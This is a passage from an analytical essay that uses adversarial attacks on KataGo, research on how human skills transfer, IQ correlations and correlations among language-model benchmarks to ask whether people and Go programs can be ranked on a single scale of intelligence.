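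Lee's win in the fourth game shows that AlphaGo could also badly misjudge a position. AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 with a mistake at move 79. Hassabis wrote during the match that AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% then, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. This delay resembles KataGo's late collapses, though the position had no large ring.

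But Lee didn't have a repeatable method. Professionals later found replies that would have countered move 78, and Lee lost the fifth game. One win in five is also unremarkable for a somewhat weaker player, so game four doesn't need the kind of explanation that Pelrine's 14 wins do.

### Other boards and other rules

Changing the board size can reverse the result between KataGo and the adversary. The adversary sets up its rings and wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. On a 9 by 9 board, KataGo is the better player.

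KataGo trains on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. Under the settings Wang and colleagues list, 35% of its training games were on 19 by 19 and only 4% were on 9 by 9. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, which received several more months of training on small boards, is much stronger on them than the main networks. The KataGo project also recommends special networks for boards larger than 19 by 19. One network can therefore play on many board sizes, but its strength at each size depends on its training at that size.

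Training also varies the rules. The network receives the scoring system and the ko rule as inputs, and the komi varies around an average of 7, mostly between 5 and 9. This should prepare it for moderate changes in scoring, but two attacks show that it hasn't learned to use all this information.

The passing trick depends on how dead stones are treated at the end of the game. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, stones stay on the board unless they are captured. The adversary held one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo's network, playing without search, then passed as if it had won, and the adversary passed too and won on the count. The network passed too early in 247 of 250 games. One move before losing by about 86 points, it estimated on average that it was ahead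 by about 135. Human players would normally have removed the scattered stones and given KataGo the win, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them, so this was a real failure at the game it was playing. The trick stopped working when KataGo used a small amount of search (32 visits).

The other attack, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, exploits the superko rule, a form of the ko rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. The network receives the superko setting as an input, but in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*,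 a forum post about the defences, Wu reported that changing the setting doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The network had apparently learned to ignore the setting, and Wu thinks this is because the choice of superko rule hardly ever affects the result.

AlphaGo Zero was much less flexible than KataGo. Its network has one output for each of the 361 points of the full board and one for passing, so it can't play on a board of another size without changes to the network. It also trained with a fixed komi of 7.5. The original AlphaGo coped well with at least one change of conditions. It won 77% to 99% of its games against three of the best earlier programs when it gave them four handicap stones.

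DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), although AlphaZero is sometimes described as a single program that mastered all three. Each copy started from random settings with the rules of its game built in, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go. The training method therefore works for more games than any of the players it produced. At Go, AlphaZero was only slightly stronger than the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, winning 60 games out of 100.

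KataGo probably stays ahead of people in ordinary play on the board sizes and rules it was trained on, because its lead is so large. It might not stay ahead on a very unusual board or under a newly invented rule.

### A missing skill or a skill with a gap

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes its title from the fact that strong human players can beat the best programs. On this reading, a player that loses repeatedly to an amateur, even with a nine-stone head start, never had superhuman skill. KataGo's mistakes support this reading. Beginners learn early that a surrounded group without enough liberties dies, whatever its shape. KataGo seems to have learned something different that agrees with this principle in nearly every game.

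The other reading is that KataGo has a real skill with a gap in it, just as a strong swimmer who panics in cold water can still swim, but would be unsafe in a winter sea. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo plays well in positions it has never seen, and it beats professionals who are trying hard to win. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that odd errors don't disprove a broad capacity.

Wu's description fits both sets of facts. He told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The second reading therefore seems to describe KataGo's skill better, provided that the gap isn't taken to be a single small weakness. Wu says that rings can differ in size, number of liberties, the state of the group inside them and many other ways, and that learning to handle one kind often doesn't help with the next. As a result, new adversaries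 keep finding rings that beat the program.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test to separate these worst cases from ordinary losses. A hypothetical observer knows when a program is about to go wrong and hands those moves to a person of ordinary skill. If the person would reliably do much better without hindsight, the program has failed in a way that a human would not. KataGo fails this test because amateurs defend correctly against the rings almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside. Losing to a stronger program wouldn't count as a failure, since the person could not do better.

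People have blind spots at Go too. For decades, professionals considered it poor play to invade the corner very early. They adopted the move after programs showed it was often good. The mistake could last because nearly everyone shared it, so few opponents knew how to exploit it. Self-play leaves rings unexplored for a similar reason.

The attacks on KataGo don't prove that programs have more blind spots than people do, because nobody has searched for human weaknesses as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's. Their adversary played about a million games against opponents that never learned from a defeat. A comparable search for human weaknesses would need a copy of Lee Sedol that started every game with no memory of the last, and it might well find a strange way to beat him.

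Novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, and they don't need a new one for each shape of ring. KataGo trained on such positions for well over a year and still lost to a differently shaped ring. At least for this part of the game, an ordinary player's understanding is more general than KataGo's, even though KataGo would beat them every time.

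## Whether human ability carries over from one setting to another

People's success against the ring attack suggests that they apply what they know to new situations better than narrow programs do, but those situations were all positions on a Go board. Psychologists have found that human ability often carries over poorly between settings that have less in common, such as a market stall and a classroom.

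### Sums at the stall and on paper

Many children in Recife, Brazil, help their parents sell fruit and snacks in the street. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, tested four boys and a girl who did this work. The children were 9 to 15 years old and had one to eight years of schooling.

An interviewer posed as a customer and asked each child what various purchases would cost or how much change to expect. Within a week, the same interviewer gave the child a formal pencil-and-paper test using problems the child had already solved at the stall, sometimes slightly altered. Some were bare sums, such as 105 + 105, and others were short word problems, such as one about someone buying bananas.

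| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases at the stall | 63 | 98.2% |
| Word problems | 61 | 73.7% |
| Bare sums | 38 | 36.8% |

A 12-year-old coconut seller got the same calculation right at the stall and wrong on paper. A customer wanted four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. The child knew that three cost 105, added 30 and then 5, and answered 140. On the formal test, the child used the school method to multiply 35 by 4. The child multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20 and carried the 2, but added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 rather than after, and wrote 200.

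The study had only five children, but the gap between the stall and the bare sums was very clear, since the lowest score at the stall was higher than the highest score on the bare sums. The gap between the stall and the word problems could have been due to chance. The formal test reused only problems that a child had got right, so one would expect scores to drop a little anyway. That can't explain much of the gap, because the children got nearly everything right at the stall.

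The children therefore performed very differently in the two settings. The study can't show a rank reversal, because all five did worse on the bare sums and their near-perfect scores at the stall leave little basis for ranking them. Showing a reversal would require other children who did better than these five on paper but worse at the stall.

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) found such children in India. In Delhi they compared 400 children who worked in markets with 200 children of similar age from nearby schools. Hardly any of the schoolchildren had ever sold anything. The researchers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each market child and paid with a large note. The schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market. For purchases, the table counts an answer as correct if the child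 got it right by the second try.

| Share correct in Delhi | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a purchase, average of three | 97% | 61% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Cost of an imaginary purchase, average of five | 76% | 96% |

The market children were better at selling and the schoolchildren at division, which is a rank reversal, at least between the groups' averages. Paper and time also mattered. The schoolchildren did better at imaginary purchases, where they could write and take as long as they liked. In a later round, children had to use mental arithmetic to solve a story problem about a shopping trip. On the first attempt, 36% of the market children and 1% of the schoolchildren got it right.

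The two groups differed in more than market experience. The schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead, and families don't send children out to work at random. The study therefore doesn't prove that selling or schooling caused the pattern, though the groups' ranking did reverse. Nerves and lack of effort don't seem to explain the pattern, since encouragement did not improve the market children's abstract subtraction and small rewards did not improve the schoolchildren's answers.

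Within the market, the children's skill carried over to new problems, but less so as the problems became less familiar. Of the Delhi market children, 96% could work out the cost of their own goods at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price. The figure fell to 69% with two items and to 61% with unfamiliar units, such as a price per piece instead of per kilogram. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe (1988) reports that child sellers who had been to school used limited aspects of school mathematics in their trade.

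Banerjee and colleagues prompted market children to think of an abstract sum as a sale, and it made no measurable difference. This is evidence against an explanation that someone who regards intelligence as a capacity of the agent could give, that the coconut seller was able to work out four times 35 all along and just used the wrong method on paper. If that were so, a reminder of the right method should have helped. The children had a real ability that they used at work every day, but it would be misleading to say they "can multiply" without saying where they can do it.

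### Picking winners at the racetrack

Predicting a horse race from past records is difficult partly because the facts interact. A fast time in the last race means less if the track was fast that day. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker (1986) concluded that some regular racegoers used extremely complex reasoning of this kind despite low IQ scores. The 14 experts in the study had an average IQ of 100.8 and the 16 non-experts 99.3, according to a review by Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), *Domain-General Models of Expertise*. If IQ is unrelated to skill at the track, half of all pairs of people will be in a different order when ranked by skill than when ranked by IQ.

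The psychologists Detterman and Spry reanalysed the data in 1988 and disputed this conclusion. Hambrick and colleagues report that, in the 1988 reanalysis, experts with higher IQs picked the top horse correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.35. Among non-experts, the correlation was −0.25. Correcting for unreliable measurement strengthened these correlations to 0.59 and −0.42. A correction that large implies that only about a third of the variation in the measurements was reliable.

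With just 14 experts, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The experts' true average IQ could also have been about ten points higher or lower than the non-experts'. The sample is too small to show whether IQ matters at the track. Ceci and Liker called their published reply "Stalking the IQ–Expertise Relation: When the Critics Go Fishing", implying that Detterman and Spry had searched the data for a correlation. The complaint is reasonable, since opposite signs in two such small groups could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't strengthen the original evidence.

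Racegoers may also be an unusual group. *Research links IQ and betting on horse racing* (2022) describes a study of more than 15,000 Finnish men, which found that those with higher numerical IQs were more likely to take part in skill-based gambling such as horse race betting and chose more complex bets. If people with low scores mostly stay away from the track, the few who become regulars may have a gift for betting. IQ would then matter less among regulars than among people in general.

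Ceci and Liker's study still supports the more modest conclusion that a low IQ score doesn't rule out complicated reasoning about something a person has studied for years. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that such knowledge doesn't transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. In Delhi, by contrast, pointing out the similarity between an arithmetic problem and a sale did not help.

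### How well test scores predict work

At least some human ability carries over from one setting to another. Short mental tests predict later job performance in many occupations, and the standardized tests used for university admission predict success in advanced study. Hambrick and colleagues put the average correlation between test scores and success in job training at about 0.50, and they conclude that general ability continues to predict performance even after long experience in a job.

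Researchers disagree about how strongly cognitive test scores are linked to job performance. For many years the standard estimate was a correlation of 0.51, published by Schmidt and Hunter in 1998. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. Most of the difference comes from a statistical correction.

An employer can measure the performance only of the people it hired. If it hired them by test score, their scores vary less than those of the applicants did, which makes the test look less useful than it was. Suppose that the correlation among employees is 0.25 and that applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores. The usual formula then estimates the correlation among applicants as

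0.25 × 1.5 / √(1 + 0.25² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.36

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied such corrections too freely. Most of the studies tested existing employees, and employers had usually not chosen them by the test in question, so there was little to correct. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees may be a narrow group for other reasons, and that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. A 2024 analysis by Sackett and others, covering only studies from this century, gave an estimate of 0.22.

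Even the lowest of these figures is well above zero, so people's ranking on the test partly carries over to the job. But with a correlation of 0.31, the person with the higher test score does the job worse in about 40% of randomly chosen pairs, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

A correlation of this size can be useful even if it doesn't predict individual performance well. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Ceci (2000) grants that general intelligence may be considerably useful as a predictor when selecting a few of many applicants, though he sees lingering problems with what the concept means. With a correlation of 0.31, an employer who hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants can expect them to perform, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean for all applicants. A typical person hired this way would do better than about 70% of the applicants.

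### Cognitive ability and skill at chess and Go

The evidence doesn't show that chess is more closely linked to general ability than most jobs are, despite popular images of chess champions. In 2016 Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies of chess players and found an average correlation of 0.22 between chess skill and cognitive ability. Results vary widely between studies. Hambrick and colleagues note that two samples of about 25 players each gave correlations near zero between IQ and chess rating, while a sample of 90 gave 0.35.

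The table compares these results with the estimates for jobs and one for Go. The last column gives the share of randomly chosen pairs whose order differs between the two measures, again assuming a bell curve. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

| What the researchers correlated | Correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability and job performance (1998 estimate) | 0.51 | 33% |
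| Cognitive ability and job performance (2022 estimate) | 0.31 | 40% |
| Cognitive ability and chess skill | 0.22 | 43% |
| Fluid intelligence and chess skill, unranked players | 0.33 | 39% |
| Fluid intelligence and chess skill, ranked players | 0.10 | 47% |
| Fluid intelligence and choosing Go moves | 0.27 | 41% |

The weaker correlation among ranked chess players seems to fit a classic theory of skill, in which general ability matters for beginners and practice matters more later. Age or the type of measurement could also explain the difference, because nearly all the unranked players were young and researchers measured their skill with a chess test instead of an Elo rating. Strong players are also a selected group, like employees who have passed a test, and this could weaken the correlation among them. In a study of poker, by contrast, working memory made about as much difference to students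 who knew a lot about the game as to those who knew little.

Two Korean brain-imaging studies of elite players of Baduk, the Korean name for Go, reported lower average IQs for the players than for comparison groups. In a 2010 study by Lee and colleagues, 16 players averaged 93.2 and the comparison group averaged 101.2. In a 2013 study by Jung and colleagues, 17 players averaged 93.1 and the comparison group averaged 100.8.

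Hambrick and colleagues call these results "somewhat puzzling". Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, and the players had about a year less education on average, which could have lowered their scores. The averages are so alike that the studies may have tested some of the same people. The results make it hard to believe that someone needs an exceptional IQ to play Go at a very high level, though it would be rash to conclude that Go experts have below-average IQs.

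A much larger study, by Masunaga and Horn in 2001, tested how well 263 Go players, from beginners to professionals, chose moves in unfamiliar positions. Their performance correlated 0.27 with fluid intelligence. Unlike in the chess results, the correlation didn't clearly change with skill. It was 0.21 for beginners, 0.33 for intermediate players, 0.27 for experts and 0.18 for the 20 professionals, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tests of reasoning and memory that used Go positions correlated much more strongly with move choice, at 0.46 on average.

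Oddly, fluid intelligence had no significant correlation with players' Go rank within any of the four groups, although rank was closely related to move choice. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the test was somewhat artificial because a skilled player can steer a real game towards familiar positions. Another, simpler reason may be that the players were grouped by skill, so rank can't have varied much within each group, which would weaken any correlation with it.

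In these studies, people's rankings at chess or Go match their rankings on mental tests only slightly better than chance. By that measure, most of the difference between strong and weak Go players must come from something other than general ability. None of the studies follows a player from one setting to another, so they don't measure whether a player's level changes.

### Whether learning a game improves other abilities

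A 2017 meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues found that chess players score higher on cognitive tests, on average, than people who don't play. Clever children may be more likely to take up the game, or less likely to give it up. Either could explain the difference even if chess lessons don't improve cognitive ability, though parents and schools sometimes take the difference as a reason to teach children chess.

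To separate these explanations, researchers have to teach some children chess and compare them with others. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined such studies in 2016 and found that children who had learned chess scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on tests of mathematics, reading and other mental abilities. But most of the studies compared them with children who had received no special activity, and any new game taught by an enthusiastic teacher might improve scores for a while.

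Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments that allowed for this. In one, 233 children were split between chess, draughts and ordinary lessons. The other, with 52 children, used Go instead of draughts. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving in either experiment. The second was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a few months of lessons are very different from a professional's training. But a large trial in 100 English primary schools also found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics a year after they ended.

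The same pattern appears outside board games. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, review the evidence on far transfer, which means applying what is learned in one subject to a distant one. They quote Sala and colleagues, who in a 2019 meta-analysis called the lack of generalization from training "an invariant of human cognition".

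Gilbert and Kim's own data suggest that this claim is too strong. Thirty American schools took part in a randomized trial of a programme that taught reading through science and social studies. Pupils who had the full three years scored higher in mathematics 14 months after the programme ended than pupils who had only the last year. Better reading accounted for about half of this gain. Most of the questions on the mathematics test were word problems, so the test overlapped with the reading the pupils had practised, and nearly all schoolwork requires reading. Skill at Go seems less likely to transfer, since few tasks outside the game involve surrounding stones.

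### From skill at Go to general ability

The studies of players suggest that Lee Sedol's strength at Go is only weak evidence that he could learn many other things. Chollet's argument that nobody is born knowing Go had made it look like moderate evidence. If the correlation of 0.22 for chess also holds for Go, a player three standard deviations above the average player in skill would have an expected IQ only about 10 points above the average player's. That player's actual IQ could easily be almost 30 points higher or lower than expected.

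However, IQ compares people only with other people. We know without looking at Lee's game record that he can follow a conversation, find his way round a new building or learn a card game from a friend, because almost every adult can. He can learn a far wider range of things than AlphaGo can, but we infer this mainly from his being human, and his skill at Go adds little evidence for it.

We have no similar background knowledge about a Go program, and the copy of AlphaZero that plays Go can't play chess. A Go professional who had never seen a chessboard could learn the rules in an afternoon but would play badly. Skill at Go would probably help little, so in this respect human skill is not so different from the program's. But the professional also has an ability to learn that the finished program lacks.

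Another program might play Go well and also have that ability. Its Go results would look the same with or without the ability, so the only way to find out is to give the program something else to learn.

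## Whether a person and a Go program can be ranked on one scale

If researchers scored Lee Sedol and AlphaGo on a hundred tasks besides Go, they would still have to decide how to combine the scores to judge which is more intelligent.

AlphaGo is better at Go than Lee Sedol if it would win most of their games under the usual rules and time limits. The Seoul match was only modest evidence of that, but the records of later versions leave no real doubt that those versions are better than he is. An opponent trained to exploit a Go program can defeat it, but that doesn't affect a comparison between these two players. The size of the gap between them also has a definite meaning, as a chance of winning, but the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this meaning doesn't extend beyond contests. If your chance of outscoring a classmate in a maths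 test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, you have climbed two equal steps on a rating scale, but you haven't necessarily gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability.

There is no agreed test for the claim that Lee Sedol is more intelligent than AlphaGo. Chollet's definition makes the claim true almost automatically, because the finished program no longer learns. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the answer depends on which of many possible sets of weights is chosen. Barack and Jaegle consider the comparison ill-posed. In everyday speech, the claim would roughly mean that Lee can do many things AlphaGo can't, and whether that puts him ahead overall depends on how much each thing counts.

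### How weights decide a ranking

Barack and Jaegle use two agents and two tasks to illustrate the problem. Agent A does the first task perfectly and fails completely at the second, while agent B is half successful at both. If the tasks count equally, A and B tie. A ranks higher if the first task counts for slightly more, and B ranks higher if the second does.

| | Task I | Task II | Total at 50:50 | Total at 60:40 | Total at 40:60 |
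|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B's total is always 0.5, and A's total is the weight of task I, so A leads whenever that weight is more than 0.5.

Weighting tasks equally is not neutral, because the result depends on how one counts the tasks. If one splits task I into two parts, and A scores 1 and B scores 0.5 on each part, equal weights on the resulting three tasks put A ahead, 0.67 to 0.5.

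The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Adding lets A's perfect score make up for its failure, but multiplying puts B ahead by 0.25 to 0. Someone choosing an autopilot might well multiply, because a system that flies perfectly but can't land is useless. Someone picking a specialist for one event would look only at the best score and choose A. Barack and Jaegle borrow a similar contrast from Crosby and Shevlin, between a "Resilient Expert" that does reasonably well under many conditions and a "Fragile Genius" that is superb under very few. In their view, nobody can say which is more intelligent without first favoring some conditions over others.

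We can rank two agents without choosing weights when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at some. The dominant agent never ranks lower, whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. For example, an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 dominates one with 0.7 and 0.6, and also ranks higher if we multiply the scores. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. It also depends on the list of tasks, since no agent dominates another over all computable environments.

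Lee and AlphaGo are one of the unranked pairs. AlphaGo is better at Go, and Lee is better at nearly everything else.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that animals, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Under this definition, generality comes in degrees but varies along a huge number of dimensions.

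They imagine someone trying to reduce all this to a number by listing the types of task, weighting them, scoring a system on each and combining the scores, perhaps with a penalty for incompetence at anything important. One such model might give the system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different score. It is hard to decide, for example, whether to count human vision. Making out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs in the same total as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human minds do, while including it would require deciding how much weight to give it relative to solving puzzles.

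Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and AI "strange". They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the image that are invisible to people. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered images that people can't see, which casts doubt on critics' conclusion that these programs never grasped what a strawberry is. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither one odd failure nor one brilliant result, such as a high score on an IQ test, settles whether a system has broad ability.

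That is right about a single result on its own. How much a result adds to other evidence depends on how strongly abilities correlate in the kind of agent tested. We know enough about children to say that one who reads fluently at four will probably do well in other subjects too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the general point, since they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak.

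Their suggestion that human abilities correlate weakly is less convincing. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several separate intelligences. But *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different mental tests. Abilities that these tests leave out, such as grasping objects or reading emotions, may correlate less strongly.

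### Rough comparisons

We can confidently make some comparisons of intelligence without an exact scale. Few people would hesitate to call a chimp more intelligent than a dandelion, though both are well adapted to their ways of life. This counts against the reasoning of a writer in The New Atlantis who, discussing the views of the technology author Kevin Kelly, calls it meaningless to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is the most intelligent because all three are equally well adapted.

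Humans and octopuses are harder to rank because octopuses are better at some things, such as coordinating eight arms. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight to give each ability. Humans still rank higher unless a few octopus specialities are weighted heavily. Humans can use language and build boats, and differences that large keep them ahead under any weighting most people would call reasonable.

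The same calculation is easy for Lee and AlphaGo. Score them 0.2 and 0.8 at Go, their shares of the games in Seoul. Suppose that AlphaGo scores 0 at everything else and that Lee averages 0.5. If Go has weight w, Lee leads when

0.2w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.8w

which holds as long as w is below about 45%. Even if Lee averaged only 0.1 elsewhere, AlphaGo would need Go to count for more than 14% of the total.

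Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that people drew up the list of other tasks. This is a serious objection to ranking humans above octopuses, because a list full of tasks for suckers and camouflage might reverse the order. It has much less force against ranking Lee above AlphaGo in breadth, because AlphaGo would fail at the octopus's tasks too. AlphaGo would rank at or near the bottom on almost any list that doesn't include a lot of Go. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede the same about chess machines, which they call narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every plausible measure gives the same order, the order isn't arbitrary, even though any particular score would be.

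Some weights are also easier to justify than others, because people compare agents for a purpose. A hospital choosing an assistant has good reason to weight tasks by how much they matter to patients. Barack and Jaegle say that researchers who want to predict how an agent would do in a human-like environment should make their tests as close as possible to human tasks and conditions. A purpose won't always determine the weights, but it does rule out many of them, such as those that count each of the 361 possible first moves in Go as a separate task.

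None of this helps much when two agents are each good at many things. A person and a modern chatbot have such different strengths that people with sensible purposes could rank them either way. Breadth is also different from skill at any one thing, as the argument about Magnus Carlsen showed, and someone who cares mainly about such skill could reasonably be more impressed by AlphaGo.

People who argue about superintelligence also disagree about whether a common scale exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. Aaronson gave a qualified yes, saying he couldn't define it exactly but that certain things an AI could do would persuade him it had arrived. Pinker gave a firm no. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, replied that Pinker himself defends the statistical validity of the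 g factor.

Her reply doesn't settle the matter, because g describes differences among people and may not extend to machines. The possibility of a system that outperforms people in nearly every domain gives Aaronson better support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system would outrank people under nearly any weighting of those domains, so the idea makes sense without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people are much more likely to build systems with a mixture of great strengths and weaknesses, but that prediction doesn't make the idea of superintelligence incoherent.

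### Correlations among AI models

Constantin's argument gains some support from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because their abilities correlate with one another as human abilities do. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73.

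Later studies used other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor among 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one among 19 models with scores on all five tests, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one among 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. The table gives the share of variation in scores that one general dimension accounts for. The studies calculated this share in different ways, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

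| Who was tested | Number of tests | Share for one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| People, as Ilić and Gignac summarize earlier work | Varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 | 75% |
| 96 configurations (Zhu) | 12 | 79% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

The figures for AI are less impressive than they look, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose that two abilities are uncorrelated among models of the same year, and that scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average score on both rises by 20 points a year, models from four successive years will show a correlation of about 0.95. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a school that takes children from five to fifteen, because both increase with age.

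Removing the effect of release date weakens the general dimension but does not eliminate it. Its share fell from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data and from 74.5% to 59.6% in a separate analysis by Zhu. Zhu also describes a result from Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the human figure. This adjustment may remove too much, since size could be one of the causes of general ability.

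The choice of tests may also raise the correlations. Ilić and Gignac used long tests, with a median of 300 questions, so luck hardly affected the scores, and none tested spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The correlations may also be higher because models learn from overlapping text and their developers often try to raise scores on the same tests.

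A single score leaves out some of the differences between AI models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a general dimension that accounts for about half the variation in models' benchmark scores and a second that accounts for much less. Models at one end of the second dimension are good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness." *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a single capability score, acknowledges that one model could rank above another in coding, for example, but below it in understanding images.

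To measure how much information is lost by reducing test results to one number, Zhu predicted scores on each of four tests that imitate paid professional work from scores on the other eleven tests. With the statistical methods that worked best, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on scores with a variance of 1. The improvement is small, and with another family of methods one factor predicted better than three.

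Krakauer sees stronger evidence of specialization, inferring that models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the general dimension from the five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But most of this negative correlation comes from the method itself. The five tests had almost equal weight in the general dimension, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on at least one other, and with five tests this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, all ten correlations stayed positive.

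*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports a more specific trade-off across 12 tests of physical and spatial understanding. The general dimension ranked models much as ordinary tests did, with a correlation of 0.95. But among equally capable models, those better at reasoning about space in videos tended to be worse at comparing several images.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the correlations: a "deep" one, in which one underlying ability improves performance on many tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores. AlphaGo is its example of the contingent case, because making it superhuman at Go gave it no other ability. Early language models fit the deep explanation better, because training them just to predict text made them good at many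 language tasks that had previously needed specialized programs. To distinguish the two explanations, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for correlate with scores on the other tests, but this is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

A good result on one test is therefore fairly strong evidence that a new language model will do well on others, but a good result at Go isn't evidence that a Go program will do well at anything else. The correlations within each group also don't put people and models on a common scale. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, for example, people did far better at its games than the leading models. Those models could differ from one another along a single dimension, and people could differ along a single dimension too, but it might not be the same one.
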